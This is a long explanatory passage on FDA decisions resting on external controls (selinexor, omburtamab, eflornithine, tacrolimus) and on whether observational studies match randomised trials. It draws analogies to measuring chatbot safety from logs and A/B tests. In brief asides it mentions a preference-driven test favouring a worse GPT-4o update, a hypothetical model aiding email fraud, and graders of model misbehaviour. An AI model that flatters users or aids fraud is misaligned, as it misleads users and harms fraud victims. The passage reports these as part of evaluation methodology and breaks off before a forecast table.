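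The last row of the table doesn't show that selinexor fails to prolong life. Its interval runs from a 75 per cent reduction in the death rate to a 58 per cent increase. The width depends mainly on the number of deaths in each group, *d*₁ and *d*₂. As an approximation, the ends of the interval are the hazard ratio divided and multiplied by

e^(1.96 × √(1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂)).

The second comparison had 20 deaths in each group, which gives a factor of 1.86 and reproduces the published interval of 0.26 to 0.91. The last comparison has a factor of about 2.5, which implies only about six deaths among the 13 record patients. If the true hazard ratio were 0.63, a study would need roughly 36 deaths in each group before its interval would typically exclude 1.

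In the last row, the record patients have the longer median survival, even though the hazard ratio favors selinexor. The two measures can easily disagree in a group of 13, because a median depends on when one or two patients near the middle of the group died, while the hazard ratio uses every death. The rise from 0.49 to 0.63 could also be partly chance, so we can't tell how much of the original difference came from bias and how much, if any, came from selinexor.

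### Were the trial patients sicker?

Karyopharm's best argument was that the remaining differences between the groups worked against its drug. STORM's patients had received a median of seven earlier treatment regimens, compared with five for the patients in the records. Ninety-six per cent of the trial patients had disease refractory to carfilzomib, pomalidomide and daratumumab, three of the five standard drugs, compared with 53 per cent of the record patients. If the trial patients were sicker and still lived longer, the true benefit could be larger than the hazard ratio suggested.

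The records give this argument some support. *Overall survival with oral selinexor plus low‐dose dexamethasone versus real‐world therapy* (Richardson, Jagannath and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, reports separately on the 20 record patients who were refractory to all three of those drugs. Their median survival was 5.2 months. The other 16 survived long enough that the analysts couldn't calculate a median.

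FDA replied that a long treatment history can also be a sign of resilience. People with fast-growing myeloma may die after two or three regimens, so those who reach a seventh are the survivors of a group that has already lost its most vulnerable members. Epidemiologists call this effect depletion of susceptibles. STORM's patients were diagnosed about 78 months before the index date, compared with about 42 months for the record patients. In the second comparison, 30 of the 64 trial patients were diagnosed before 2011, but none of the 37 record patients were. FDA presented the effect only as a possibility, but that was enough to make the direction of the bias uncertain.

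In the 2020 paper, Richardson and colleagues tried to adjust for the differences between the groups with a statistical model. They used the 64 record patients to estimate how survival depended on factors such as haemoglobin and the number of earlier regimens, then predicted how long STORM's patients would have lived on other treatments. The hazard ratio against that prediction was 0.35 (0.14 to 0.85), even more favourable to selinexor than the unadjusted figure.

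In the model, patients who had received more earlier regimens had a worse outlook. But no patient in the records had received more than eight, while a quarter of STORM's patients had received ten or more and one had received 18. The model extrapolated to these people from patients unlike them, and it assumed what FDA doubted. When the paper repeated the method on the smaller groups with matching index dates, the ratio was 0.33, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 1.15.

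### The evidence behind the approval

FDA approved selinexor in July 2019 without relying on the survival comparison. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market on an early sign of benefit while the company runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The early sign was the response rate in STORM, where 31 of 122 patients (25.4 per cent) had at least a partial response, with a median duration of 4.4 months.

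A response rate can often show a drug's effect without a control group, but here every patient was also taking dexamethasone. In older studies, high-dose dexamethasone alone had produced responses in 10 to 27 per cent of patients. Of 56 patients given selinexor without a planned steroid, one had responded, and that patient had also taken dexamethasone.

On 26 February 2019, FDA's cancer advisory committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approval until BOSTON, a randomised trial, had results. As The Hospitalist reported, the drug's supporters argued that these patients' disease had already stopped responding to steroids, so low-dose dexamethasone was unlikely to explain a 25 per cent response rate. They also pointed out that older studies were a poor guide, because patients had only recently begun living long enough to become resistant to so many drugs. David Harrington, a biostatistician on the committee,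 objected that BOSTON wouldn't settle the question either, because it used a different dose and drug combination in a different kind of patient.

Karyopharm then submitted early response data from BOSTON and narrowed its request to patients who had essentially run out of approved options. Of the 83 STORM patients in that group, 25.3 per cent had responded. Pink Sheet's *Xpovio Avoided Complete Response Letter Through Late-Cycle Submission Of BOSTON Data* credits the late data with helping the drug, sold as Xpovio, avoid rejection. FDA still had doubts about the dose and side effects. Sixty per cent of the patients in this part of STORM had a serious adverse event, and FDA required a further randomised trial of lower doses.

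BOSTON eventually found a benefit, but not the longer survival that Karyopharm had tried to show with the records. According to *Novel Non-Immunologic Agents for Relapsed and Refractory Multiple Myeloma*, a 2021 review, adding selinexor to two other drugs lengthened the median time before the disease progressed or the patient died from 9.3 to 13.9 months. The trial's 402 patients had received a median of only two earlier lines of treatment. A later review, *An evaluation of selinexor's clinical trial portfolio*, found no improvement in overall survival in any disease in which researchers had tested the drug. In one randomised trial in acute myeloid leukaemia, patients on selinexor had worse survival than those on their doctors' choice of treatment. These trials don't directly test survival in patients like STORM's, but they are a reason to doubt that selinexor halves the death rate.

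### Illustration: the same error with a chatbot

In an invented example, a company offers a new chatbot model alongside its old one, and 10,000 people start using each. Each model harms 3 per cent of its users in the first month and 1 per cent of the remaining users in the second, and everyone who is harmed stops using the product.

An analyst compares all users of the old model with people who chose the new model and were still using it after a month. The old model harms 300 people in the first month and 97 in the second, which together make up 4.0 per cent of its users. The analyst counts 9,700 users of the new model, of whom 97, or 1.0 per cent, come to harm. The new model looks four times as safe because the 300 people it harmed in the first month had stopped using it, so the analyst did not count them.

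The analyst can fix this by following everyone from their first conversation with either model, including those who leave. Both rates are then 4.0 per cent. In a real comparison without random assignment, confounding could make the new model look safer even with the right index date. Matching users on age and purpose could help if the company has that information, but it would leave fewer harms to compare. With ten harms in each of two equally large groups, the 95 per cent interval would run from the observed ratio divided by 2.4 to the observed ratio multiplied by 2.4, even if each group contained a million users.

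## Borrowed controls rejected and accepted: three drugs

With selinexor, FDA could rely on tumour responses and set the survival comparison aside. For two later drugs, omburtamab and eflornithine, the main evidence was a comparison with an external control, so FDA could not set it aside. Both drugs were for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, and the same FDA division reviewed them. Its outside advisers voted 16 to 0 against omburtamab in October 2022 and 14 to 6 in favour of eflornithine in October 2023.

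### Omburtamab and the German registry

Omburtamab is an antibody that carries radioactive iodine. Doctors infuse it into the fluid around the brain when a child's neuroblastoma has come back in the brain or its lining. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, enrolled 94 such children between 2004 and 2018, and 54 per cent were alive three years after the relapse. Y-mAbs Therapeutics, which had taken over the drug, compared the hospital's patients with children in Germany's childhood cancer registry.

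The registry had several strengths. It covers at least 95 per cent of German children with cancer, and the patients Y-mAbs used had joined national neuroblastoma trials after their first diagnosis, between 1990 and 2015. Of the 120 whose cancer had relapsed in the brain or its lining, 85 had received cancer treatment afterwards, and 79 were known to have had surgery, radiotherapy or chemotherapy. Only 15 per cent of those 79 lived three years.

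In its briefing document, FDA (2022) nevertheless called the registry group "not fit-for-purpose as a comparator". The biggest problem was the treatment children had received before omburtamab. *131I-Omburtamab for neuroblastoma with central nervous system or leptomeningeal metastases* (Barone, 2022), FDA's slides for the meeting, reports that 95 per cent of the New York children in the main analysis had received craniospinal irradiation, which treats the whole brain and spine. None of the registry patients had, and the registry held no further details of the type or dose of their radiation.

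Within the registry, children who had more kinds of treatment lived longer. Median survival was 9.9 months among all 79, 16.0 months among the 35 who had radiotherapy and at least one other treatment, and 29.8 months among the 21 who had all three kinds of treatment. The extra treatment may have prolonged their lives, or doctors may have given all three only to children who were fit enough and lived long enough to receive them. Either way, three-quarters of the New York children had received all three, so they would probably have outlived the average registry patient even without omburtamab.

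Median survival had also improved, from 9.6 months for relapses before September 2005 to 15.7 months afterwards, and every New York child belonged to the later period. (Y-mAbs had gone back to 1990 partly because FDA encouraged it to collect as many patients as possible.) The comparison also suffered from immortal time bias, because Y-mAbs counted survival from when a child began the last type of treatment before omburtamab, and the New York children then waited a median of 3.1 months for their first dose. Of the 79 registry patients, 24 died within that time.

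FDA's reviewers corrected for these problems one after another, comparing 77 New York children with a shrinking, weighted group from the registry.

| Comparison | Registry patients | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy and at least one other treatment | 34 | 0.62 (0.32–1.20) |
| Also restricted to relapses from September 2005 | 17 | 0.91 (0.41–2.02) |
| Also counting New York survival from the first dose | 17 | 1.02 (0.48–2.16) |

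In the last row the apparent benefit is gone, although the interval still runs from about half the death rate to about double. Even this comparison may be biased in omburtamab's favor. It no longer counts the New York children's wait toward their survival, but it still includes early deaths in the registry, and a child who died that early in New York would never have entered the trial. None of the rows corrects for craniospinal irradiation.

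A second trial might have helped by showing that omburtamab shrank tumours. Y-mAbs reported responses in 7 of 20 children with visible disease. But the two independent radiologists disagreed about all seven, three of these children had no confirming scan, and three of the remaining four had received other cancer treatment between scans.

FDA had refused to accept Y-mAbs' first application for review. The company resubmitted in March 2022, before the two sides had agreed on a plan for auditing the control data or on what to report about radiotherapy, according to FDA's (2022) addendum to the briefing. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), the advisers cited the confounding and the lack of a clear response rate. A few recommended emulating a target trial, which means writing down the randomised trial one would have liked to run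 and applying its rules to the records. FDA then declined to approve the drug (Ryan, *FDA Issues Complete Response Letter for Omburtamab BLA for Pediatric Metastatic Neuroblastoma*).

### Eflornithine and the earlier trial

Children take eflornithine tablets for two years after standard treatment has put high-risk neuroblastoma into remission. The drug is meant to prevent relapse, after which fewer than one child in ten survives five years. In 2015 the FDA told the researchers developing it that they would need a randomised trial. They continued with single-arm studies instead, and the encouraging results they published made a randomised trial harder to run.

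The company, US WorldMeds, took its controls from ANBL0032, a large randomised trial of immunotherapy, which is the last stage of standard treatment. Researchers had therefore collected the control data under a protocol, rather than taking them from records of routine care. In the eflornithine group, 85 of the 90 children had also just finished immunotherapy in ANBL0032. After immunotherapy, the eflornithine group took the drug, while the controls had only check-ups. All the hospitals in the eflornithine study had also taken part in ANBL0032.

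The main outcome was event-free survival, the time until the cancer returned or progressed, a second cancer appeared, or the child died. FDA (2023) reports 14 such events among the 90 treated children and 79 among 270 matched controls, with a hazard ratio of 0.48 (0.27 to 0.85). For death from any cause, the ratio was 0.32 (0.15 to 0.70).

### How propensity-score matching works

The company arrived at those 270 controls in six steps:

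1. It chose factors known by the end of immunotherapy that might predict relapse. Ten went into the propensity score, among them age, stage at diagnosis and response to earlier treatment.
2. It applied the same entry rules to both groups and dropped anyone with missing values, which left 91 treated children and 516 possible controls.
3. It pooled the two groups and fitted a model that predicted, from the ten factors, who had taken eflornithine. The predicted probability is the child's propensity score.
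4. It matched each treated child with three controls who had similar scores. It also required the same status for MYCN, a gene whose extra copies make the disease more dangerous. One treated child dropped out at this step.
5. It checked that the groups were now alike. Extra copies of MYCN were present in 44 per cent of both groups, for example, and the median ages were 2.9 and 3.1 years.
6. It compared their outcomes.

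Matching children on one number, their estimated chance of taking the drug, can balance ten factors at once. Suppose that two children each had a 15 per cent chance of taking eflornithine, judging by everything on record, but one is older and the other has a more advanced tumour. If nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice and the risk of relapse, which of them took the drug was a matter of luck, as in a randomised trial. Across many such matches, the ages and stages even out between the treated and untreated groups.

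Matching can balance groups only on characteristics that were recorded, and ANBL0032 had no data on household income, the tumour's chromosomal changes, or how active the children were at the end of immunotherapy. The families in the eflornithine group had also chosen to join a second study, and the reasons for that choice may have affected how their children did.

Propensity score matching also fails when the groups don't overlap. If a model of the omburtamab data included craniospinal irradiation, nearly every irradiated child would get a score close to 1, and the registry would contain nobody to match with them. If the analyst left irradiation out, the matched groups could look alike on every factor in the model and still differ on irradiation, which mattered most. An AI company would have the same problem if it launched a new model and a new safety filter on the same day. Every conversation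 with the new model would have the filter and none with the old model would, so matching users could not separate the model's effect from the filter's.

FDA's omburtamab analysis used weighting instead of matching, which keeps more patients but has the same problem. In a common version, a control with score *e* gets a weight of *e*/(1 − *e*). A score of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.25, and a score of 0.8 gives 4. At 0.99, one control counts as 99 people, so the result depends on that person's outcome.

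### Testing the eflornithine result

FDA reran the comparison under less favourable assumptions. Its slides for the advisers, Bradford (2023), in *Eflornithine (DFMO) for patients with high-risk neuroblastoma*, give these results:

| Analysis | Relapse or other event (95% interval) | Death (95% interval) | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.48 (0.27–0.85) | 0.32 (0.15–0.70) | 360 |
| Controls from the same years only | 0.63 (0.36–1.11) | 0.45 (0.21–0.98) | 359 |
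| No controls with an event in the first 123 days | 0.54 (0.31–0.96) | 0.43 (0.19–0.96) | 360 |
| First five years of follow-up only | 0.51 (0.29–0.91) | 0.34 (0.14–0.79) | 360 |
| Children treated in the US only | 0.43 (0.23–0.79) | 0.29 (0.11–0.72) | 352 |
| Several corrections together | 0.59 (0.28–1.27) | 0.16 (0.05–0.57) | 152 |

The third row addresses immortal time, because no child could start eflornithine after a relapse and the longest wait for the drug was 123 days. The analysis in the second row changed the main result most. Some controls had finished immunotherapy as early as 2005, while the treated children finished between 2012 and 2016. With controls from the same years, the ratio rose to 0.63 and the interval included 1, even though the analysis had only one patient fewer. FDA described this result as consistent with the original. It was consistent in direction, but the estimated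 reduction in the event rate fell from 52 per cent to 37 per cent.

FDA then asked how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. One measure of this is the E-value. For a ratio below 1, take its inverse, *R*, and calculate

*E* = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)).

A ratio of 0.48 gives an *R* of 2.08 and an E-value of 3.6. An unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and relapse by a risk ratio of at least 3.6 to produce the result on its own. FDA's figures ranged from 2.7 to 3.6, depending on its assumptions. Those figures apply to the best estimate, and the same formula gives only 1.6 for 0.85, the end of the interval nearest to no effect.

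Household poverty is a realistic candidate, since earlier research had linked it to a 1.9-fold higher rate of relapse and other events. FDA supposed that 35 per cent of the treated children and 70 per cent of the controls were poor. The corrected ratio is then

0.48 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.70) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 0.59.

The same correction applied to 0.63, the figure for controls from the same years, gives 0.78. So poverty alone is unlikely to explain the result, but poverty and changing care together could account for more than half of the apparent benefit.

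Seven of the 14 treated children who had an event died, compared with 57 deaths for 79 events among the controls. A drug that only prevents relapse shouldn't improve survival after a relapse. The small numbers and the treated children's shorter follow-up could explain the gap, but so could their families having better access to care.

A backup slide in Bradford's set compares 75 treated children with 75 controls from shared hospitals and gives a ratio of 0.60, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.54. But matching more closely on time and place could make the groups differ more in their reasons for taking part. Where both studies were open, about two-thirds of patients went on to join the eflornithine study, so a control from the same hospital and years would often be a child whose family had turned eflornithine down.

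### The vote and the worry about precedent

FDA had never relied on a single externally controlled trial as the main evidence for a cancer drug. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) record that many advisers worried about setting a precedent, and some feared the effect on other trials in childhood cancer. The advisers disagreed about whether a randomised trial was still possible. The six "no" voters doubted that such a design could show that a drug works, because of the confounding and bias inherent in external controls. The "yes" voters cited the unusually high quality of this control group and the laboratory evidence, including two mouse models in which eflornithine prevented or delayed tumours.

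Some members of the majority also asked whether "sufficient evidence", the phrase used in the question, meant the same as the "substantial evidence" the law requires, and left that judgment to FDA. FDA approved eflornithine in December 2023.

### Tacrolimus and a registry of routine care

Tacrolimus, sold as Prograf, suppresses the immune system so that it doesn't reject a transplanted organ. FDA had already approved it for liver, kidney and heart transplants, and doctors had long given it to lung transplant patients as well. FDA approved it for lung transplants on 16 July 2021 (FDA, *Approval Package*, 2021). The manufacturer's application (Astellas, 2021) relied on an observational study using data from the US Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients.

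This registry supplied the treated patients, whereas the German one had supplied the controls. FDA compared them with the well-documented course of transplants with little or no immune suppression, to which no one could ethically assign patients today. FDA judged the improvement "dramatic", so it did not need to match the two groups.

The registry was adequate for this purpose partly because it included every lung transplant in the country, so neither hospitals nor Astellas could select patients who were doing well. Analysts added death records from the Social Security Administration, which reduced the risk of mistaking a patient who had died for one who had stopped attending appointments. Death also needs much less interpretation than a brain scan. Astellas grouped patients by the drugs they were taking when they left hospital, which excluded anyone who died before discharge, but the resulting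 bias is small compared with the difference between keeping a transplanted lung and rejecting it.

The registry couldn't show how much of the benefit came from tacrolimus, because patients take it with other immune-suppressing drugs. Omburtamab's effect was also hard to separate from the effects of radiotherapy and chemotherapy. But randomised trials in other organs had already shown that tacrolimus worked, and published trials supported its separate contribution to the combination.

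### Pocock's conditions

In 1976, long before these decisions, Stuart Pocock proposed adding patients from earlier studies to a new trial's randomised controls, and set six conditions that these historical controls should meet. The conditions matter more for the two neuroblastoma drugs because they had no randomised controls.

| Pocock's condition | Omburtamab | Eflornithine |
|---|---|---|
| The same, precisely defined standard treatment | No: different radiotherapy and chemotherapy | Yes, up to the end of immunotherapy |
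| A recent study with the same entry rules | No: relapses dating back to 1991 | Mostly: similar rules, but some controls from 2005 |
| The same method of measuring outcomes | Yes: death | Mostly: the same scan schedule for two years |
| Similar patient characteristics | Similar age, unknown fitness | Similar on 11 recorded factors |
| The same organisation and largely the same investigators | No: Germany and one New York hospital | Partly: shared hospitals, different study groups |
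| No other reason to expect different results | No | Uncertain: families chose whether to join |

Few real control groups would meet all six. Pocock allowed for this by treating the difference between old and new controls as extra uncertainty. Among the 270 eflornithine controls, 29.3 per cent had an event, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the true rate in comparable new patients could typically differ from theirs by 5 points in either direction, the combined standard error is √(2.8² + 5²), or 5.7 points. A perfectly comparable group of about 63 patients would give the same precision. Even a million historical controls would give only the precision of about 83 perfectly comparable patients, because more records reduce chance error but not the uncertainty about how the groups differ. The same limit applies to AI logs, even when they contain an enormous number of conversations.

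### Borrowing at a discount

The power prior is a simpler way to give outside data less influence. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts from a prior distribution, describing what is plausible before the new data, and updates it. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity, here the event rate *θ*. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen, who set out the general method in 2000, raised the likelihood of the outside data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

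prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of outside data)^*a* × initial prior.

At *a* = 0 the analyst ignores the outside data, and at *a* = 1 each outside patient counts as much as a new one. There were 79 events among the 270 outside controls, so the likelihood, ignoring differences in follow-up, is proportional to *θ*^79 × (1 − *θ*)^191. At *a* = 0.5 it becomes *θ*^39.5 × (1 − *θ*)^95.5, so the 270 controls count as 135 patients with 39.5 events.

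The discount leaves the event rate at 29.3 per cent. It raises the standard error from 2.8 to 3.9 percentage points but doesn't correct any bias in the estimate. It wouldn't have changed the eflornithine result much either. Halving the control events from 79 to 39.5 in the approximate formula for a hazard ratio's interval widens the interval only from 0.27–0.85 to 0.26–0.88, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 14 events in the treated group.

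Discounting the old controls can reduce bias when the new trial has some randomised controls of its own. Suppose it has 45, of whom 9 relapse, and that this 20 per cent is the true rate now that care has improved. Adding the old controls at full weight gives an estimate of 27.9 per cent. At half weight they still outnumber the new controls three to one, so the estimate falls only to 26.9 per cent. A useless drug, with a 20 per cent relapse rate, would still appear to prevent about a quarter of relapses.

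Dynamic borrowing gives the old controls more weight the more closely their outcomes resemble those of the new controls. This protects against large differences between the two groups but not against moderate ones. With 9 relapses among 45 new controls (20 per cent), the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 8 to 32 per cent. The old rate of 29.3 per cent falls within that interval, so the method may still borrow heavily.

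Even identical overall relapse rates wouldn't prove that the groups are comparable, because differences can cancel out. Suppose half of today's patients are at high risk, and 40 per cent of them relapse, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, so the overall rate is 30 per cent. In the older data, only a fifth of patients were at high risk, but care was worse, and 50 per cent of high-risk patients and 25 per cent of the rest relapsed. The overall rate is again 30 per cent. If a company now tests a useless drug in high-risk patients and uses the older high-risk patients as controls, the drug will appear to cut relapses from 50 to 40 per cent.

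A single-arm trial doesn't permit even this check, since it has no untreated patients to compare with the historical ones. A company can compare one historical group with another, and Y-mAbs Therapeutics' *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Sponsor Briefing Document* (2022) reports such a comparison between the German registry and a European cohort. But agreement between those two groups couldn't establish that either resembled children who were well enough to travel to New York for treatment.

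In January 2026 FDA issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods, including borrowing from outside data, in trials of drugs and biological products. FDA expects companies to justify which prior information they use and how much they discount it. That makes the discount open to challenge, but someone still has to judge whether the patients in the outside data resemble those in the trial.

### What separated acceptance from rejection

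In FDA's strictest analyses, the confidence intervals for both neuroblastoma drugs' main outcomes included 1, so statistical significance doesn't explain why FDA decided differently on them. But eflornithine's estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.63 in the corrections shown above, while omburtamab's rose from 0.62 to 1.02. FDA could also name a specific treatment difference large enough to explain omburtamab's apparent benefit, but to explain eflornithine's, it had to suppose an imbalance that nobody had observed.

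The companies also prepared differently. US WorldMeds discussed its analysis plan with FDA several times in 2021. FDA gave its advice without seeing individual patients' data, although both sides knew the overall results of the two studies. FDA inspectors later verified US WorldMeds's control data, whereas Y-mAbs applied without an agreed audit plan.

Tacrolimus shows that routine records can support an approval. But its effect was too large for ordinary bias to explain, and randomised trials in other organs also supported the drug. Eflornithine's effect was more modest, and its controls came from a trial that most of the treated children had also been in. Neither decision is a precedent for using routine records alone to show a modest effect. An AI company that compares a new model with last year's ordinary logs and reports a third fewer harms is relying on weaker evidence than FDA accepted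 in either case. Its evidence would be closer to eflornithine's if the controls came from an earlier randomised test of the same product, with the same kinds of users and the same harm detector.

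## Do observational comparisons agree with randomised trials?

The selinexor and neuroblastoma cases show how a comparison with external data can go wrong, but a few decisions are not enough to estimate how often this happens. Researchers estimate this by using routine records to answer questions that randomised trials have already answered, then comparing the results.

### Writing down the trial first

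Many of these studies use target trial emulation, the method that a few of FDA's advisers recommended for omburtamab. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (2026) lists the parts of the target trial's protocol that researchers must specify and then imitate. The chatbot column below is an illustration.

| Part of the trial | Imitation with insurance claims | Imitation with chatbot logs |
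|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Patients whose diagnoses and prescriptions meet the trial's entry rules | Users who meet the same conditions before trying either model |
| Treatments | Starting drug A or starting drug B | Starting the new model or starting the old one |
| Assignment | Matching on recorded characteristics, in place of chance | The same |
| Start of follow-up | The first prescription | The first conversation |
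| Outcome | Diagnosis codes, hospital stays and deaths | Flags from one detector, or a survey |
| Analysis | A plan that predates any comparison of outcomes | The same |

The written protocol mostly prevents timing mistakes, such as Karyopharm's different index dates for its two groups. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study of when to start dialysis. The study's target trial emulation gave hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the randomised trial. Traditional analyses, which allowed survivor bias, reversed the association.

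According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* (2024), the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation is that the emulation lacks random assignment. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects that records can't reproduce blinding either, and that the word "emulation" suggests a closer likeness to a trial than such data can achieve.

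### Thirty-two imitated trials

RCT DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project, applied this approach to 32 drug trials, mostly in heart disease, diabetes, blood clots and lung disease. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. (This is a different Wang from the author of the 2026 review.) The team used three US insurance databases and chose only trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders it could find in them. It also required enough patients to match each trial's statistical power, so the project tested observational comparisons under favourable conditions.

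For each trial, the team registered a protocol, matched patients by propensity score on more than 100 characteristics, and only then compared outcomes. Insurance databases contain no placebo patients, so for ten trials the team used people starting another drug instead, one it didn't expect to affect the outcome.

Matching sometimes removed most of the bias. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug against placebo, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87. Insurance claims data gave 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

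The team fixed three yes-or-no tests of agreement in advance. For the first, the trial and the database study had to reach the same conclusion about statistical significance, with partial credit if the database study met the trial's standard for non-inferiority but also suggested superiority. For the next, the database estimate had to fall inside the trial's 95 per cent interval. The last test asked whether chance could explain the gap between the two estimates, and required a value between −1.96 and 1.96 for

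*z* = (trial estimate − database estimate) / √(SE²_trial + SE²_database),

where the estimates are usually logarithms of hazard ratios and SE is the standard error.

| | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion about significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Gap small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |
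| Correlation between the estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Even a second randomised trial wouldn't always agree with the first, because both estimates vary by chance. If the two trials were the same size, the second estimate would fall inside the first trial's interval only about 83 per cent of the time, and would pass the *z* test 95 per cent of the time. So the close imitations did nearly as well as repeat trials might have, and the others did much worse. Removing one or two outlying trials moved the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86, so it is less reliable than it looks.

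The average difference between trial and database estimates was almost zero, but individual pairs could be far apart. The 95 per cent range of the differences, converted back from logarithms, corresponds to multiplying or dividing a hazard ratio by nearly 1.5. If a database study finds a hazard ratio of 0.67, or about a third fewer events, a trial of the same question might find a ratio anywhere from 0.46 to 0.99. Only some of that spread is chance error, which larger databases would reduce.

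### Why close imitations agreed more often

The team decided what counted as a close imitation after the work was done. An imitation didn't count as close if the trial's patients started the drug in hospital, where claims don't record it, or if the drug's effect took a long time to appear. Nor did it count if patients had to stop an existing treatment on joining, or if the trial had first screened for people who responded to one of the drugs. The criteria are sensible, but a team that knows which imitations disagreed with their trials can easily find sensible reasons for the disagreement.

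IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, and the observational study that imitated it found statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The hazard ratio was 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the imitation. IMPACT's patients had to give up their usual maintenance treatment when they joined, which can cause temporary flare-ups. Patients in ordinary care don't do this, so the two studies may have measured different things, and both could be right. Confounding could also explain the gap, and we can't tell which explanation is correct from the two hazard ratios alone.

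Closely imitating a trial did not guarantee the same result either. The ONTARGET trial compared two blood-pressure drugs and found no difference, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. Its imitation in insurance data was classed as close but gave a hazard ratio of 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.90, so anyone with only the insurance data would have reported a clear benefit.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, reanalysed 29 of the pairs. They measured how far the disagreements exceeded what chance would produce, with 1 meaning no excess. Adjusting for the "close" label reduced the figure only from 1.90 to 1.72. Adjusting for three specific mismatches (starting in hospital, stopping existing treatment and delayed effects) reduced it to 1.003, so these would explain nearly all of the excess. But Heyard and colleagues chose the three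 by comparing 1,024 possible models on 29 data points, and called the analysis exploratory. Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*, got broadly similar results with a different measure of replication, but they used the same 29 pairs.

The 2026 review is a better check because it covers 106 pairs from 49 studies, and 77 of the pairs come from outside RCT DUPLICATE. The general pattern held up, with a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close imitations. The detailed explanation did not hold up, because stopping existing treatment showed no association with disagreement, and the review's final model, which included delayed effects and starting in hospital, explained only about 10 per cent of the variation.

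Another weakness is that the researchers usually knew the trial's result before they began, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. RCT DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials before they came out, and both predictions passed all three tests. But one of those trials, PRONOUNCE, had an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any plausible prediction would have fallen inside it. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 16 observational studies that came out before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality, although they weren't explicit emulations of the trials.

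Disagreement is common outside this carefully designed work. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) covers 346 meta-analyses that pooled both kinds of study. In 37.6 per cent of them, the randomised and non-randomised studies led to different statistical conclusions about the drug, and in 15.6 per cent their results differed by more than chance would explain. There was again little bias on average, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide about one drug.

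By the same standard, a well-designed comparison of AI logs deserves some weight if it shows harms falling by half, but very little if it shows a fall of 10 or 20 per cent.

### Randomising users instead

AI developers can often avoid the problem by running randomised experiments. A drug company needs hospitals, consent forms and usually years to run a randomised trial, whereas a chatbot company can randomly assign accounts to two versions of a model and compare them within days. Random assignment balances the two groups even on user characteristics the company never recorded. Both groups also use the product during the same weeks, and the same detector scans both. The company still has to count people who stop using the product.

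Such an experiment works well for common harms that show up quickly in the logs, but rare harms require many more users. Suppose the old model seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 during the test and the new one harms 2 in 100,000. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the company needs about 2.5 million users in each group, even with a perfect detector. It would then expect roughly 25 harms in one group and 49 in the other. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would need about 250 million users in each group.

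A two-week test will also miss slow harms such as emotional dependence, and the company can't extend the test for long if it wants to give everyone the better model. People who don't use the product are missing from both groups. If a new model writes more convincing fraudulent emails, any victims who have accounts are spread evenly between the two versions, so comparing the versions won't reveal the harm to them.

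Comparing two versions of a chatbot also can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. If both give the same bad medical advice, the ratio of their harm rates is 1. A company could randomly offer access to people who don't yet use the product, but it would have to follow those not offered access through surveys or medical records, because they leave no logs.

Researchers running a randomised trial must still choose which outcome to measure, and a test that measures what users like can favour a worse model, as happened with the A/B tests before OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. A company also can't randomise people between its own product and a rival's using its logs alone, so claims to be safer than a competitor will usually still rest on observational comparisons.

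### Checking forecasts against real traffic

Before releasing a model, a company has only its evaluations to judge it by, so it needs to know whether they predict behaviour in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and generated the next reply with the new model. An AI grader labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labelled real conversations with the new model (about 700,000 for GPT-5.4).

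With this method, two models can answer exactly the same message, an advantage that no drug study can have. The advantage lasts for only one reply, because the user might have responded differently to the new model's answer.

The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing evaluations, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Nine categories across three releases gave 27 cases, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the existing evaluations in 7. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right in 8 and the existing evaluations in 9. A developer can't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, so it is fairer to compare the methods on all 27 cases, where the simulation was right in 20 and the existing evaluations in 16.

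For GPT-5.4, the team registered its hypotheses before release. It revised the forecasts afterwards, but before anyone on the team had inspected the real rates. These are five of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

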